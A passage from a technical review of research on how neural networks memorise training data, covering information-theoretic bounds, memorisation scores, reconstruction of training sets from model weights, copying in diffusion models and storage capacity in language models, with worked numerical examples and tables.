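The proofs also assume that subpopulations are unrelated. But real bird species have feathers and beaks in common, so a learner that has seen many species could guess which details of a new species matter. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this would weaken the bound, but they expect some memorisation to remain necessary whenever examples mix useful and irrelevant details that the learner can't tell apart.

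### Sparse examples contain fewer bits

The bound grows in proportion to $d$ because each coordinate is close to a fair coin flip, which is worth a full bit. A rare feature is usually absent, so its coordinate is worth much less. If $n$ independent features each have frequency $p$, the entropy of the list of features present in one example is

$$n\left[p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}\right].$$

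No model can retain more than this about which features an example contains. The following values exclude the strengths of the active features, which would add some bits per active feature.

| Features, $n$ | Frequency, $p$ | Active per example, $k$ | Bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 114 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 10 | 147 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 100 | 1,141 |

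The second row describes the toy autoencoder's data. Each example has 10,000 coordinates but contains only about 100 bits of information. Ten times as many features would add only 33 bits if $k$ stayed at 10, but would multiply the total by ten if each feature's frequency stayed at 0.001. For sparse examples, the number of input dimensions is therefore a poor guide to how much a model could retain, and $k$ matters more.

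### More examples of the same kind

A second example from the same subpopulation helps the learner because any coordinate where the two differ is not fixed. In the synthetic data, each subpopulation has about 830 coordinates that are not fixed. On average, about 415 of them still look fixed after two examples, 52 after five and fewer than one after eleven. Brown and colleagues note that about $\log d$ examples are enough to identify the fixed coordinates exactly, after which the model can store a few of those and discard everything else.

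Their lower bound covers only singletons, so it doesn't show what happens with between one and $\log d$ examples. Feldman, who also worked on the 2021 paper, returned to this problem with Kornowski and Lyu in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025). They consider a simpler decision, whether a new point belongs to a given subpopulation or to a background of unrelated points. The learner has $R$ examples of that subpopulation.

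The data processing inequality states that processing can't create information. A model learns about future examples only through its training set, so it can't contain more information about a future example than about the training set. A strong data processing inequality limits the share of the model's retained information that can be about a new example. If that share is at most $s_R$, and the decision requires some minimum amount of information about the new example, the model has to retain at least $1/s_R$ times that minimum. Feldman and colleagues then subtract what the model may have learned about the subpopulation itself, leaving only information about the particular training examples.

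They apply this to points scattered around an unknown centre according to a bell curve. Two points from the same subpopulation are only weakly correlated, just enough for one example to support an accurate decision. Averaging $R$ examples removes some of their individual noise, so $s_R$ grows roughly in proportion to $R$. The required memorisation is then at least of order

$$\frac{d}{R}.$$

When $R$ is below about $\sqrt{d}$, a simple method almost achieves this bound by averaging the examples and keeping only about $d/R$ coordinates of the average. With $d = 10{,}000$ and ten examples, that is about 1,000 coordinates, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the coordinates are binary and weakly correlated in the same way, the bound is similar, but memorisation becomes almost unnecessary once $R$ exceeds about $\sqrt{d}\log d$. A majority vote at each coordinate then recovers the subpopulation's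 centre, which the model can store instead of anything specific to its examples.

In the task with fixed coordinates, the requirement falls much faster, as

$$\frac{d}{4^R},$$

for $R$ up to a small multiple of $\log d$. Each additional example eliminates about half of the coordinates that had only looked fixed. This roughly doubles the share of truly fixed coordinates among those that remain. The number of coordinates needed for a reliable comparison falls with the square of that share, so it drops to about a quarter.

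| Examples of the same kind, $R$ | Points around a centre | Strings with fixed coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 6% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.4% |

The percentages compare the order of the requirement with that for a single example. Both tasks have the same number of dimensions, but repeated examples reveal the relevant dimensions more clearly in one than in the other. A few examples are enough to isolate an exact shared pattern, but if the pattern is a slight tendency across all the dimensions, the model has to keep many details even after dozens of examples.

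For a dataset with many subpopulations, Feldman and colleagues prove that the requirements for each one add up. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common subpopulations and about 6,900 examples, an average of about seven each. Only about seven subpopulations would be singletons, so the 2021 bound would be almost zero. But in the bell-curve task, each subpopulation requires about $d/7$ bits, or about $145d$ in total. Feldman and colleagues describe this total as almost proportional to $Td$, which is true if one ignores logarithms, but in this example the logarithms reduce it to about 2% of $Td$.

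### How many parameters can hold a dataset?

The lower bounds don't determine how large a model must be before whole examples can be reconstructed from its parameters. Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2026) study this question in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, using a random-features model. The model passes each input through a layer of fixed random weights, applies a non-linear function, and predicts the label from a weighted sum of the results. Training adjusts only the weights in that sum. These results are the "random features". They are quantities the model computes from the input, not properties of the data.

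Fitting $T$ labels means solving $T$ equations, which generally takes at least $T$ adjustable parameters. A dataset with $d$ coordinates per example contains $dT$ unknown numbers, so the same reasoning suggests that reconstructing it takes about $dT$ parameters. Iurada and colleagues illustrate this with 100 photographs of frogs and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images. Each image has $32 \times 32$ pixels and three colour values per pixel, so $d = 3{,}072$. The two thresholds are

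$$T = 100 \qquad \text{and} \qquad dT = 307{,}200.$$

In the experiment, the training error disappeared once the model had more than 100 parameters, but the reconstruction error stayed high until the model had on the order of $dT$ parameters. With ten times that many, the reconstructed images looked almost identical to the originals.

Iurada and colleagues support the law with a theorem about any $T$ candidate inputs whose random features can be combined to give those of every training example. If the number of parameters is much larger than $dT$, each candidate must be close to a real training example. This depends on the non-linear function, because in a linear model the features of blended training examples could also be combined in this way. The theorem leaves open the possibility that the candidates include one example twice and miss another. The researchers rule this out only for $T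 = 2$, though they expect that it can be ruled out more generally.

The theorem also assumes knowledge of every combination that the training examples' random features can form, but a trained model's weights give only one. In experiments above the threshold, the researchers recovered the training set by searching for inputs consistent with that one combination. They haven't proved that such a search must succeed.

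The same method worked in networks whose layers were all trained. The parameter counts for these networks include only the last layer.

| Images | Model | $T$ | $dT$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes | Random features | 100 | 307,200 | Error falls around $dT$ |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Random features | 20 | 245,760 | Reconstruction works at $10dT$ |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | Two-layer network | 10 | 30,720 | Error starts to fall above $dT$ |
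| CIFAR-10, ten classes | Two-layer network | 100 | 307,200 | Images nearly identical at $4dT$ |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | Deep residual network | 10 | 30,720 | Error falls above $dT$ |

Counting only the last layer's parameters greatly understates the network's size. A two-layer network with ten outputs needs 3,072 hidden units to have 30,720 parameters in its last layer, and its first layer has another 9.4 million. When the error starts to fall, the network's total parameter count is therefore about 300 times the threshold. The experiments support a law about the last layer, but they don't show that a network with $dT$ parameters in total would reveal its training set.

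The experiments were also small, and the researchers had every trained weight and the last layer's starting values, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. Weight decay didn't change the result. Removing some of a network's connections after training didn't prevent reconstruction either, though reconstruction then required a larger original network.

Iurada and colleagues tentatively suggest that full reconstruction is impossible below the threshold, because a model with limited numerical precision can't store enough bits. An uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes 24,576 bits. At roughly 3.6 bits per parameter, the capacity measured in language models, storing one would take about 6,800 parameters, or 2.2 per coordinate. But images can be compressed, and a model too small to store the whole dataset could still store a few unusual examples.

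Sparse data like the toy autoencoder's may follow a different law. The theorem assumes that examples have length $\sqrt{d}$ and no extreme values. If only $k$ coordinates are active, each must have size about $\sqrt{d/k}$, which becomes too extreme for the theorem as $d$ grows with $k$ fixed. Such examples also contain far fewer than $d$ unknown numbers, so by the equation-counting argument, fewer parameters might be enough.

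### When irrelevant features affect predictions

A model that retains an irrelevant detail may also use it to make predictions. Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, split each input into a core part, which determines the label, and a spurious part, which is unrelated to it. In their experiments with images, the spurious part was a border of random noise. They trained a model on the full images, then showed it only the noise from a training image. Because the noise is unrelated to the label, a model that gives the right label more often than chance must have memorised which noise went with which label.

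They express the effect as a product. Let $z_1$ be a training example and $z$ any other input, such as the noise alone. Adding $z_1$ to the training set changes the model's output on both, and in the models they analyse,

$$\text{change on } z = \text{alignment}(z, z_1) \times \text{change on } z_1.$$

The change on $z_1$ measures stability, and a stable model changes little. It is closely related to Feldman's memorisation score, since both compare models trained with and without the example. To define the alignment, let $r(z)$ be the part of the model's internal features for $z$ that no combination of the other training examples' features can reproduce. Then

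$$\text{alignment}(z, z_1) = \frac{r(z) \cdot r(z_1)}{r(z_1) \cdot r(z_1)}.$$

Suppose a photograph of a cat has the label 1, and a model trained without it would output 0.4. Training on the photograph raises the output by 0.6, to 1. If the alignment between the photograph and its noise is 0.25, the output for the noise alone rises by 0.15. If the model had already predicted 0.95 without training on the photograph, its output for the photograph would rise by only 0.05, and its output for the noise by about 0.01.

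For a model that fits its training data, the change on $z_1$ equals the error it would have made without that example. The average squared change is therefore the model's error on new data. Bombari and Mondelli use this to show that the covariance between the output on the noise and the true label is at most

$$\gamma\,\sqrt{\text{error on new data}}\,\sqrt{\text{variance of the labels}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the typical alignment.

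They calculate $\gamma$ exactly for a two-layer network trained so that its weights stay close to their starting values. In this network, $\gamma$ depends on the activation function and on $\alpha$, the share of the input's coordinates that are spurious. In one of their examples, the derivative of the activation function is a constant plus a linear term, which gives $\gamma = \alpha^2$. In another, a seventh-degree polynomial replaces the linear term, which gives $\gamma = \alpha^8$.

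| Spurious share, $\alpha$ | Alignment with linear term | Alignment with seventh-degree term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.00002 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.10 |

The alignment depends on the share of coordinates that are irrelevant, not on the total number. If an input has 500 relevant and 500 irrelevant coordinates, doubling both leaves $\alpha$ at 0.5. Adding 1,000 irrelevant ones instead raises it to 0.75, which more than doubles the alignment in the first example. For the random-features model, Bombari and Mondelli prove only a lower bound on $\gamma$, which also rises with $\alpha$.

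The experiments agreed with these predictions. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, larger training sets improved accuracy on ordinary test images and reduced accuracy on noise alone. The activation function with the seventh-degree term led to less memorisation. Fully connected, convolutional and residual networks showed the same effect of training-set size, even though the theory doesn't cover them.

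Memorisation falls as accuracy improves in Bombari and Mondelli's setting but is necessary for accuracy in Brown and colleagues', because the settings differ in what the other training examples can teach the model. All of Bombari and Mondelli's images follow one labelling rule, so more data makes any single image easier to predict and leaves less to memorise. A singleton in Brown and colleagues' task has a label that appears nowhere else in the training set, so the model can't predict that label without having seen the example, however well it does on other subpopulations.

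## Do image classifiers and diffusion models memorise as the theories predict?

Brown and colleagues generated their training strings, so they knew which ones were singletons. In a collection of photographs, nobody knows what the subpopulations are or how often each one occurs. Researchers who test the theories on real images therefore have to estimate which images a model has memorised, and they usually need an indirect measure of rarity as well.

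### Estimated memorisation scores

For a dataset of 50,000 images, calculating every memorisation score directly with a standard error below 0.1 would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) needed only a few thousand because they trained each model on a random 70% of the dataset. They trained 4,000 models on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues later used the same approach for text.

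With $t$ models, the expected squared error of each estimate is at most about

$$\frac{1}{0.3\,t} + \frac{1}{0.7\,t},$$

which gives a standard error of at most 0.035 for CIFAR-100 and 0.05 for ImageNet.

The method estimates something slightly different from Feldman's score, because each model is also trained without 30% of the other images. Suppose two nearly identical photographs share a label that a model couldn't learn from the rest of the dataset. Feldman's score is near zero for each, because a model trained without one can still learn the label from the other. But about 30% of the models trained without one are also trained without the other, so the estimated score for each is about 0.3. With three such photographs, the estimate falls to about 0.09.

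On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had an estimated score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of images at random. The difference is small, but the high-score images included outliers and mislabelled photographs, whose removal should not hurt accuracy. The larger drop therefore suggests that the other high-score images were especially useful, as the long-tail theorem predicts.

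The theorem also predicts that a memorised image helps with new images of the same rare kind. In ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class where the training image had a score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 0.15. The pairs included 1,462 test images, about 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended strongly on only one training image. If their effects are additive, the pairs account for at least half a percentage point of accuracy.

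Searching more than 60 million same-class pairs for large effects will turn up some overestimates. But most of the large-effect pairs Feldman and Zhang inspected looked obviously alike, which noise in the estimates wouldn't produce. This is the best evidence that memorised labels carry over to similar images, as Feldman's analysis had assumed for neural networks.

Memorisation mattered much less on MNIST than on photographs. Feldman and Zhang attribute this to the digits' low variability and the large number of examples per class. In Feldman's terms, MNIST has few subpopulations, each with many examples. This fits the theory, but MNIST also differs from photographs in many other ways.

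### How far to trust the scores

Versions of the estimate that use less compute are noisier. For the set-up in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025), the same kind of bound guarantees only that the variance is below 0.016, so the standard error could be almost 0.13, which is enough to move many images across a cut-off of 0.3.

The scores also miss duplicated images. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) measures memorisation by how sharply a model's error changes around each image, which requires only one training run. Its results largely matched Feldman and Zhang's published scores, but the images with the sharpest changes included duplicates that those scores had missed. One reason is the same as for the Bible verse in the first section. The paper also suggests that Feldman and Zhang may have stopped training before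 their models had memorised everything.

Other measures agree with memorisation scores to very different degrees. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) found no correlation on CIFAR-100 between the scores and three measures of how hard an image is to learn. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar, 2026) found a rank correlation of −0.76 between the scores and a measure of how well an image's own class covers it in the network's output space, relative to the whole dataset. Poorly covered images tended to have high scores. Poor coverage resembles local data sparsity, although the network has learned the distances. The measure identified only 88 of the 500 images with the highest scores, where chance would give five. The scores on CIFAR-100 cluster at both ends of the range, so noise may largely determine which images rank in the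 top 500.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* reports no correlation between the memorisation scores and a network's accuracy at predicting a random label for each image. Both measures can still be correct. A typical photograph of a dog has a low memorisation score because the network can learn its label from other photographs. If the label is random, other photographs don't help, and the network has to memorise the label however typical the photograph looks.

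### Random labels and the cost of each example

Random labels therefore allow a test of pure storage. If a network stores each example separately, the number of times it has to see an example shouldn't depend on how many others there are. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) tested this with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They trained it on the true labels, on random labels, and on images of random pixels, using between 3,125 and 50,000 examples. Each pass through the data shows every example once, so they counted passes until the network got 95% of its training examples right.

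The number of passes fell as the dataset grew, even when the labels were random. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, it followed

$$t_{95} = a + \frac{b}{T},$$

with $b$ between 72,000 and 78,000 for all three kinds of data. The limit $a$ differed. Setting $b$ to 75,000 gives the following values.

| Data | Limit, $a$ | Passes with 3,125 examples | Passes with 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
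| True labels | 10.3 | 34 | 12 |
| Random labels | 34.7 | 59 | 36 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 53 | 31 |

Attri and Guth conclude that networks don't learn even arbitrary pairs of images and labels independently. Their result rules out the simplest form of independent storage, in which each example needs the same number of presentations whatever the size of the dataset. But it doesn't show that storing one example helps a network store others that have something in common with it, and the images of random pixels have nothing in common.

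There may be a simpler explanation. Each update used 108 examples, so the total number of updates needed to reach 95% is

$$\frac{T}{108}\,t_{95} = \frac{aT}{108} + \frac{b}{108}.$$

The last term is about 700 updates and is nearly the same for all three kinds of data. The network may need about 700 updates before it can learn anything quickly, after which each example needs a fixed number of presentations. With a small dataset, those initial updates draw on fewer examples, so the network sees each one more often. If this is right, the network could store examples nearly independently of one another once training is under way.

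Attri and Guth also increased the batch size and learning rate in proportion to the dataset's size, which kept the number of updates per pass constant. The network still needed fewer passes to memorise random labels as the dataset grew. A start-up period could explain this too, because the learning rate was 16 times higher for the largest dataset than for the smallest, so each update changed the network more. With random pixels, larger datasets no longer reduced the number of passes needed, and the network did not fully memorise the three largest datasets within 100 passes. The researchers ran each setting only once, and they offer the formula as a description of their results rather than a law.

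The network's capacity was closer to what was expected. With a fixed batch size, the width needed to fit random labels grew roughly as $T^{0.4}$, and the width needed for random pixels grew as $T^{0.5}$ to $T^{0.7}$. Since the number of weights grows with roughly the square of the width, these widths correspond to about $T^{0.8}$ weights for random labels and $T^{1.0}$ to $T^{1.4}$ for random pixels. Counting equations, as Iurada and colleagues did, suggests that the number of parameters needed is proportional to $T$, an exponent of 1, which is within the combined range of 0.8 to 1.4.

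In a separate experiment, Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on the same data from different random starting points. Networks trained on random labels agreed almost perfectly on the training images but made confident, conflicting predictions on new ones, whereas networks trained on true labels largely agreed on new images too. The networks trained on random labels would also have agreed if they had given each new image the label of its nearest training image, using the same measure of distance. The effect of a memorised label on predictions for other images therefore depends partly on chance, except perhaps when those images closely resemble the memorised one, as in the cases Feldman and Zhang found.

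### How to recognise a copy

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from training images. It then generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. A model with the lowest possible training error could generate only copies of its training images, so a diffusion model produces new images only to the extent that it falls short of this minimum.

To identify copies, researchers commonly compare a generated image's distance $d_1$ from the nearest training image with its distance $d_2$ from the second nearest. They count it as a copy if

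$$\frac{d_1}{d_2} < \frac{1}{3}.$$

An output at distance 2 from its nearest training image and 10 from the second nearest has a ratio of 0.2 and counts as a copy. It would not count if the nearest image were at distance 8, which would give a ratio of 0.8.

The ratio has two weaknesses. If the training set contains an image twice, the ratio is undefined for an exact copy, because its distance to both is zero, and close to 1 for a near copy. Copies of isolated images also pass the test more easily. Suppose the model reproduces two training images, each with an error of 2 at right angles to the direction of its nearest neighbour. The first image's neighbour is at distance 10, which gives a ratio of about 0.2, and the second's is at distance 4, which gives about 0.45. Only the first reproduction counts as a copy, though both are equally accurate.

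### More copying in sparse regions

Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, argue that a model copies training images that have few others nearby. They start from the ideal solution, which places a small cloud of probability around each training image. Where many clouds overlap, they merge into a smooth distribution, and the model can generate images that lie between the training ones. If a cloud is isolated, the model can only copy the image at its centre.

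Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the probability that a new example falls within a fixed distance of point $x$. Merger and Goldt call this local coverage. The expected number of training examples near $x$ is $T p_{\text{in}}(x)$, and the probability that there are none is

$$(1 - p_{\text{in}})^T \approx e^{-T p_{\text{in}}}.$$

They prove that if $T$ grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, the change is abrupt in very high dimensions. The model generalises at $x$ if $T p_{\text{in}}(x)$ is above 1 and memorises if it is below. A dataset of 10,000 images would therefore cover a region that holds a thousandth of the data, because about ten images would fall in it, but not a region that holds a millionth.

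The condition $T = 1/p_{\text{in}}$ has the same form as the recurrence rule for the toy autoencoder, but it applies to whole neighbourhoods instead of single features. This makes a large difference when features recur but their combinations almost never do, as in the toy data. A model that measures similarity between raw inputs would have to memorise such data, but one that has learned the features could treat new combinations as familiar. Merger and Goldt acknowledge that their theory assumes the first kind of model and that real networks may be closer to the second.

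They tested the idea by training diffusion models on subsets of CIFAR-10 and of CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits that they shrank to 32 × 32 pixels and converted to greyscale. They measured how isolated each training image was by its average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours. After a million training steps, they generated 4,000 images with each model and assigned each one to its nearest training image. For each training image, they calculated the share of its assigned outputs that were copies.

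In both datasets, the more isolated a training image was, the more it was copied. Copying decreased as the training set grew, first in dense regions and last in sparse ones, so a single model could produce both copies and new images. When Merger and Goldt replaced the generated images with unseen real ones, $d_2/d_1$ hardly varied with isolation. This control shows that the dataset's geometry isn't the whole explanation, but unseen images aren't near copies, so the control doesn't correct for the ratio's bias towards isolated images.

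When the number of training steps is fixed, a larger dataset also means that each image is repeated less often. Over one million steps with 100 images per step, a model with 1,000 training images is trained on each one 100,000 times, while a model with 20,000 is trained on each one 5,000 times. Some of the decrease in copying may therefore come from less repetition rather than better coverage. Comparisons between isolated and crowded images within one model don't have this problem.

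The models also copied photographs of trucks and cars more than aeroplanes and ships. Merger and Goldt found that the aeroplane and ship images were closer together, probably because of their uniform blue backgrounds. Measured by pixel distance, even a very unusual aeroplane would seem well covered if it were photographed against a plain sky.

### Earlier copying of common examples

Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*. They used artificial strings built in a hierarchy, much as a sentence consists of phrases and a phrase of words. Each string starts as one of six symbols. At each level, every symbol has four possible rules, one of which replaces it with two others. After four levels, the string has 16 symbols.

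This grammar allows about 6.4 billion strings, and the researchers trained their models on 20,000 distinct ones. At one level of the grammar, they made the frequency of the $r$-th most common rule proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$, the four frequencies are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. A string's probability is the product of the frequencies of its rules, so the researchers knew exactly how rare each string was.

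The models first learned to generate valid new strings and later began to copy training strings. At each stage of training, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues generated 100,000 strings and recorded when each training string first appeared. Strings made with common rules appeared earlier on average, and the time to first appearance rose roughly linearly as the logarithm of the probability fell. This held when frequencies were uneven at any of the three lower levels, but not at the top level.

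Chance can't explain the pattern. When the uneven rules are at the second level and $\alpha = 1$, even the most probable kind of string is expected to appear about 0.00006 times on average among 100,000 strings sampled fairly from the grammar. Repetition can't explain it either, since each string occurred only once in the training set, although parts of a string could recur in other strings.

The models copied parts before they copied whole strings. To measure this, the researchers had to allow for parts that match the training set by chance. Suppose the training set contains a fraction $f$ of all valid parts of some kind, and $N_c$ of the $N_g$ valid parts that the model generates match it. The share of copying beyond chance is

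$$\lambda = \frac{N_c - N_g f}{N_g(1 - f)}.$$

If $f = 0.2$, 200 of 1,000 generated parts are expected to match by chance. If 360 match, $\lambda = (360 - 200)/(1{,}000 - 200) = 0.2$. For parts of eight symbols (half a string), $\lambda$ rose before whole copies became detectable, and it rose fastest for parts made with common rules. Around the time copying began, the models also generated common rules too often and rare ones not often enough.

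Larger networks copied much sooner. With $\alpha = 1$, a network with 4,096 channels per layer produced more than 95% copies within 4,000 passes through the data, while one with 256 channels barely reached 10% after 100,000 passes. Datasets with more rare rules took longer to memorise, especially when the rare rules were at a high level of the hierarchy.

The same order appeared in photographs. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 10,000 CelebA portraits and estimated how common each portrait was from 38 labelled attributes, such as baldness, and how these attributes occur together. The model copied portraits with common combinations of attributes earlier, and by the end of training 29% of its outputs were copies. With 1,000 training portraits, 98% of the outputs were copies, and the trend was similar but less regular.

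### Can both results be right?

The choice of dataset doesn't explain the conflict, since both groups found their pattern in CelebA using the one-third ratio. The difference between persistence and speed seems at first to be a better explanation. Merger and Goldt compared models trained for the same number of steps on different numbers of images, whereas Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues followed one training set over time. A model could copy common images first and still need far more data to stop copying rare ones.

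But this can't be the whole answer. If a model copies common images first, there should be a period when it copies them and not the rare ones. Merger and Goldt looked at single models at a single point in training and found more copying of isolated images. The two groups must have ranked the images differently, counted copies differently, or examined their models at stages when the pattern of copying differed.

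They certainly ranked the images differently. A portrait can have common attributes and still be far from every other portrait in pixels because of its background or pose. The artificial training strings are all isolated when compared whole, since even the most probable kind of string would recur only about 0.00001 times on average in a training set of 20,000. The coverage theory therefore predicts that a powerful enough model will eventually copy them all, as the largest network nearly did, but it doesn't predict the order, which depended on how common the strings' parts were.

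The definitions don't resolve everything, however. Merger and Goldt also divided CelebA by attributes and found a higher rate of copying for portraits with hats. Only about 5% of the portraits have hats, and these were more varied, so a rare attribute and isolation in pixels went together here.

The way each group counted copies may explain more. Merger and Goldt measured the share of an image's nearby outputs that were copies. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues recorded the first copy, which also depends on how many outputs the model generates near that image. For example, a common portrait might be nearest to ten outputs, 30% of them copies, and a rare portrait nearest to four, 50% of them copies. The rare portrait has the higher rate, but the common one has three copies to the rare one's two, so its first copy will tend to appear sooner. The excess of common features just before copying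 begins would produce this kind of imbalance in the number of nearby outputs.

The distance ratio is biased in the same direction, because it makes isolated images easier to count as copied. This could exaggerate Merger and Goldt's result. If the rare portraits in the other study were isolated, the bias should also have made them appear earlier, yet they appeared later. The artificial strings avoid this bias because only an exact match counts as a copy.

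The results most likely differ because common parts help a model reproduce an example sooner, while close neighbours make an output near that example less likely to be a copy. Researchers could test this by training one model on CelebA, calculating both kinds of rarity for every portrait, and comparing the number of copies with the share of copies throughout training. Neither group retrained its models without particular images, so the results don't measure memorisation as Feldman defines it.

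### Nearly one-hot codes for memorised images

These studies identify copies from a model's outputs. The analysis of denoising autoencoders by Zhang, Li and colleagues, described earlier, also predicts what should happen inside the network. Under the conditions given there, a noisy version of stored image $i$ produces the code

$$h \approx (0, \dots, 0,\; r_i\,X_i \cdot X_i,\; 0, \dots, 0),$$

where $r_i$ is the factor by which the stored copy is shrunk. The code is nearly one-hot, meaning that one unit is strongly active and the rest are close to zero. If the network has learned patterns shared by a group of images, an image from that group should activate several units.

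Zhang, Li and colleagues measured the difference by the standard deviation of the units' activity. With eight units, the code $(8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ has a standard deviation of 2.6, while $(2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 1)$ has the same total activity but a standard deviation of 0.7. They applied this measure to three real diffusion models by adding a little noise to a generated image, passing it through the network and recording the activity of one intermediate layer. In all three models, memorised images produced activity with the higher standard deviation.

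| Model and training data | Images tested | Memorised images detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, LAION | 1,000 | 96.1% |
| DiT, ImageNet | 1,000 | 91.2% |
| EDM, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 98.4% |

Half the images in each test were memorised. For the second and third models, the researchers left out borderline cases. They counted an image as memorised only if its similarity to a training image was above 0.9, and as new only if the similarity was below 0.5. Detection would be harder in ordinary use. If one output in a thousand were a copy, a detector with the first row's accuracy would flag about ten new images for every copy it found.

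The predicted one-hot code is a special case of a data-point feature. It requires at least as many units as stored examples, and each example's direction must line up with a single unit. In the toy autoencoder with two hidden dimensions, each stored example has its own direction but not its own unit, and it usually activates both units. When Zhang, Li and colleagues trained their autoencoder on overlapping images, its columns became a roughly perpendicular set of directions that could be combined to form the training images. A stored image would then generally activate several units.

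A high standard deviation in a real model also doesn't show that one unit stands for one image, because a few units could be very active for many different memorised images. A second test gives better evidence. The researchers measured how the network's output changed with small changes in its input. Almost all the change near a memorised image was along a single direction that matched the image, while the change near a new image spread over several directions that reflected patterns in the data. Henighan and colleagues called a direction specific to one training image a data-point feature.

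After the small autoencoder had memorised its training set, even unseen images produced concentrated codes, because they activated whichever stored images they resembled. Olah's measure had a similar problem with odd-looking digits. To show that a concentrated code comes from storing a particular image, researchers would need to compare that image's codes in networks trained with and without it.

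The researchers trained the CIFAR-10 model on a set with deliberately duplicated images, and they found that duplication had the same effect in the ImageNet model. Because duplicates play a large part in these tests, the results are closer to Jermyn's experiments with repeated examples than to the theory of rare examples.

### Direct tests and proxies

Experimenters can set the frequencies of known features only in the artificial strings. The studies of real images use other quantities in place of feature count and sparsity.

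| Study | What the researchers varied | Measure of rarity |
|---|---|---|
| Feldman and Zhang | Which images each model saw | None, inferred from memorisation scores |
| Attri and Guth | Dataset size, width, labels and pixels | None |
| Merger and Goldt | Dataset size | Pixel distance to neighbours (proxy) |
| Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues, strings | Frequencies of rules | Known probability of each string (direct) |
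| Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues, portraits | Training time, dataset size and model size | Estimated probability of attributes (proxy) |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | Dataset size and duplication | None |

Even the experiments with strings test only part of what the toy theories predict. If each rule counts as a feature, the grammar has 96 features, and every string uses 15 of them. Changing $\alpha$ makes some rules more common and others rarer, but it doesn't change the number of features, the number active in each string or their average frequency. Doubling the number of rules per symbol would be much closer to the comparisons made with the toy autoencoder, because it would double the number of features and halve their average frequency while each string still used 15 rules.

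## Do language models memorise as the theories predict?

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues wrote the grammar for their artificial strings, so they knew the rules behind them. Nobody has a list of the rules behind English text. A feature of ordinary text might be a word, a legal tone or the fact that a sentence answers a question, so researchers can't count the features in a collection of text or say how often each one occurs. They measure other properties of the text instead.

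| Proxy | What it measures | Closest quantity in the theories |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | How often a whole passage occurs | Frequency $p$, if the passage counts as one feature |
| Token entropy | How many tokens are in use and how evenly | A mixture of feature count $n$ and frequency $p$ |
| Intrinsic dimension | How many directions a passage's tokens vary in | Perhaps active features per example, $k$ |

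The entropy of a random string depends on both the number of features and how often each one occurs. Suppose a string has 64 positions, each token is drawn independently from $V$ equally likely possibilities, and each feature is a particular token at a particular position. Then there are $n = 64V$ features, each present with probability $p = 1/V$, and every string contains $k = 64$ of them. The string's entropy is $64\log_2 V$ bits. Doubling $V$ doubles the number of features, halves their frequency and adds 64 bits. But entropy also rises if $V$ stays the same and the tokens become more equal in frequency, so we can't tell from entropy alone which of two texts has more features.

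### How many bits a model can store

Morris and colleagues measured capacity on strings of this kind, with $V = 2{,}048$. Each token carries 11 bits and doesn't help to predict any other, so a model can beat chance only by storing the strings. Their models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters and the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained each model for a million steps, with 2,048 strings per step.

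As the dataset grew, the number of bits a model stored rose and then levelled off. The plateau averaged 3.5 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.8 for those trained with 32-bit numbers, so most of the extra precision didn't go into storage. Morris and colleagues regard these values as lower bounds, because better-trained models might store more. With 8 million strings, a model saw each string about 256 times and still stored less than its plateau amount. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter, using artificial facts.

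One model had eight layers, a hidden width of 256 and 6.86 million parameters. It stored 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 per parameter. Each string contains $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits, so the model could hold about 35,700 strings. The table shows what this capacity allows for other dataset sizes.

| Strings | Bits in the dataset | Largest share stored | Bits per string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 million | 100% | 704 |
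| 35,700 | 25 million | 100% | 704 |
| 100,000 | 70 million | 36% | 251 |
| 1,000,000 | 704 million | 3.6% | 25 |

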